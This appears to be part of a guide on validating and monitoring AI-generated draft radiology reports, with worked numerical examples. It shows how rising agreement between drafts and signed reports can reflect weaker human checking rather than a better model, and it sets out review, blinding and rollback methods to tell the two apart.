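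| Monitor | Disagreements between drafts and signed reports, plus expert review of a sample | A sudden change after an update, or a slow rise in confirmed errors | Find the cause, and pause drafts if patients are at risk |
| Intervene and reassess | The same measures as before, on the same test exams and on new ones | The fix improves one condition but worsens another | Return to the earlier version or stop drafting for that condition |

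Validation can start with shadow deployment. A department could collect drafts for several thousand exams, have radiologists review the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, and save the results as a baseline. It should also record the model's version number so it can connect a later change in performance to an update.

The department needs to look at how each radiologist uses the drafts, as well as the average. If nine radiologists check drafts carefully and one signs every draft unchecked, the average will still look fine. The department should use the results to fix the process rather than discipline individuals, because radiologists who fear punishment may make pointless edits to appear careful.

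For continuous monitoring, the department can use Kottler's method, in which a language model compares signed reports with drafts and radiologists check a sample of the agreements and disagreements.

The department also has to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose it reads 2,000 chest X-rays a week, and the draft and signed report normally disagree on an important finding in 3% of them, or 60 exams. Chance alone would rarely take the weekly count below 37 or above 83, so the department should investigate a count of 95 immediately. For a condition with only ten disagreements a week, the count could vary from about one to 19 by chance, so the department should judge it over a month or a quarter.

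When something goes wrong, the department needs to be able to switch off drafts for one type of exam without losing them for other exams. It should agree with the vendor in advance on how to return to an earlier version and how much notice it will get before updates. After any fix, it should repeat the original tests, since retraining a model to find more rib fractures could make it worse at something else.

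### When drafts and signed reports agree more often

A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that the drafts are good, because radiologists will also accept more drafts if they check less carefully. Agreement is still an appealing measure of quality because software can calculate it for every exam. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study*, for example, lists a high rate of drafts accepted without modification among the encouraging results of Hong's study.

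In this invented example, radiologists make no important change to 88% of drafts in January and 94% in June. Each draft has at most one important error, and radiologists change only drafts that are wrong.

| Per 1,000 exams | January | June, if the model improved | June, if checking got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an important error | 150 | 75 | 150 |
| Errors that radiologists corrected | 120 | 60 | 60 |
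| Errors left in signed reports | 30 | 15 | 90 |
| Agreement | 88% | 94% | 94% |

Agreement rises by the same amount in both cases, but signed reports contain half as many errors in one and three times as many in the other. All the remaining errors are in exams where the draft and signed report agree, so reviewing only disagreements would miss them all.

The department can find out whether the model had improved or checking had got worse by having radiologists review exams in which the draft and signed report agreed, 200 from each month. The reviewers should read the images before seeing any report, and should not know which month an exam came from. They would expect to find about seven errors in the January sample. In the June sample, they would expect about three if the model had improved, or 19 if checking had got worse.

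It can also run the January and June versions of the model on the same set of exams, for which experts have already established the correct answers. If the June version doesn't make fewer errors, improvement in the model cannot explain the rise in agreement. The exams must be ones the vendor didn't use for training, because the model could do well on those without having improved in general.

A third check is to hide the draft for a random 5% of exams and compare it with the report the radiologist writes unaided. If agreement rises only when radiologists can see the draft, they are probably relying on it more. If it also rises for hidden drafts, the model's drafts have become more like the radiologists' reports. The model may have improved, or it may have learned to leave out true findings that radiologists routinely delete. The review of the images would help show which.

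Both explanations can be true at once. Suppose the June model makes 100 errors per 1,000 exams instead of 150, but radiologists correct only 60 of them. Agreement is again 94% and the model is clearly better, yet 40 errors reach signed reports instead of 30. In that case, the department should keep the June model and improve how radiologists check its output, rather than go back to the January model.
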